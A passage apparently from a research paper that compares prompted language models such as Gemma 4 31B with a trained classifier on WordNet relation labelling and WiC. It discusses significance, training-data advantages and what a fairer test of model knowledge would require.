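The classifier takes no prompt, so its score is the same in both settings. When the prompt includes examples, more language models beat the classifier on antonymy and fewer beat it on hypernymy than when it doesn't.

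The overall comparison also depends on which relations are included. Without examples in the prompt, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.44 and the classifier scored 0.35, but the difference was not significant. The test was for an advantage across all three relations, and Gemma was far ahead on antonymy and hypernymy but far behind on holonymy.

The classifier's results show that the glosses contain information about part-whole relations, so the test items are a less likely explanation for the language models' failure. The results do not show that the language models have less knowledge, because the classifier learned how WordNet applies each relation from many labelled pairs, while each prompt contained at most five. The classifier's training also gave extra weight to rare relations, and it could not give an invalid answer. Luna's tendency to avoid answering "holonym" might disappear after similar training.

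Trained systems for WiC have the same advantage. Magnini and colleagues report that the best one for the Italian version had an F1 of 85.0. It could learn how strictly to judge sameness of meaning from 2,805 labelled training items.

A fairer test of what the language model knows would give it the same training as the classifier, or train the same kind of classifier on its internal states, as the probing studies did. The direct comparison is fair for choosing a system to label thousands of gloss pairs, as long as it includes the cost of the classifier's labelled training data.
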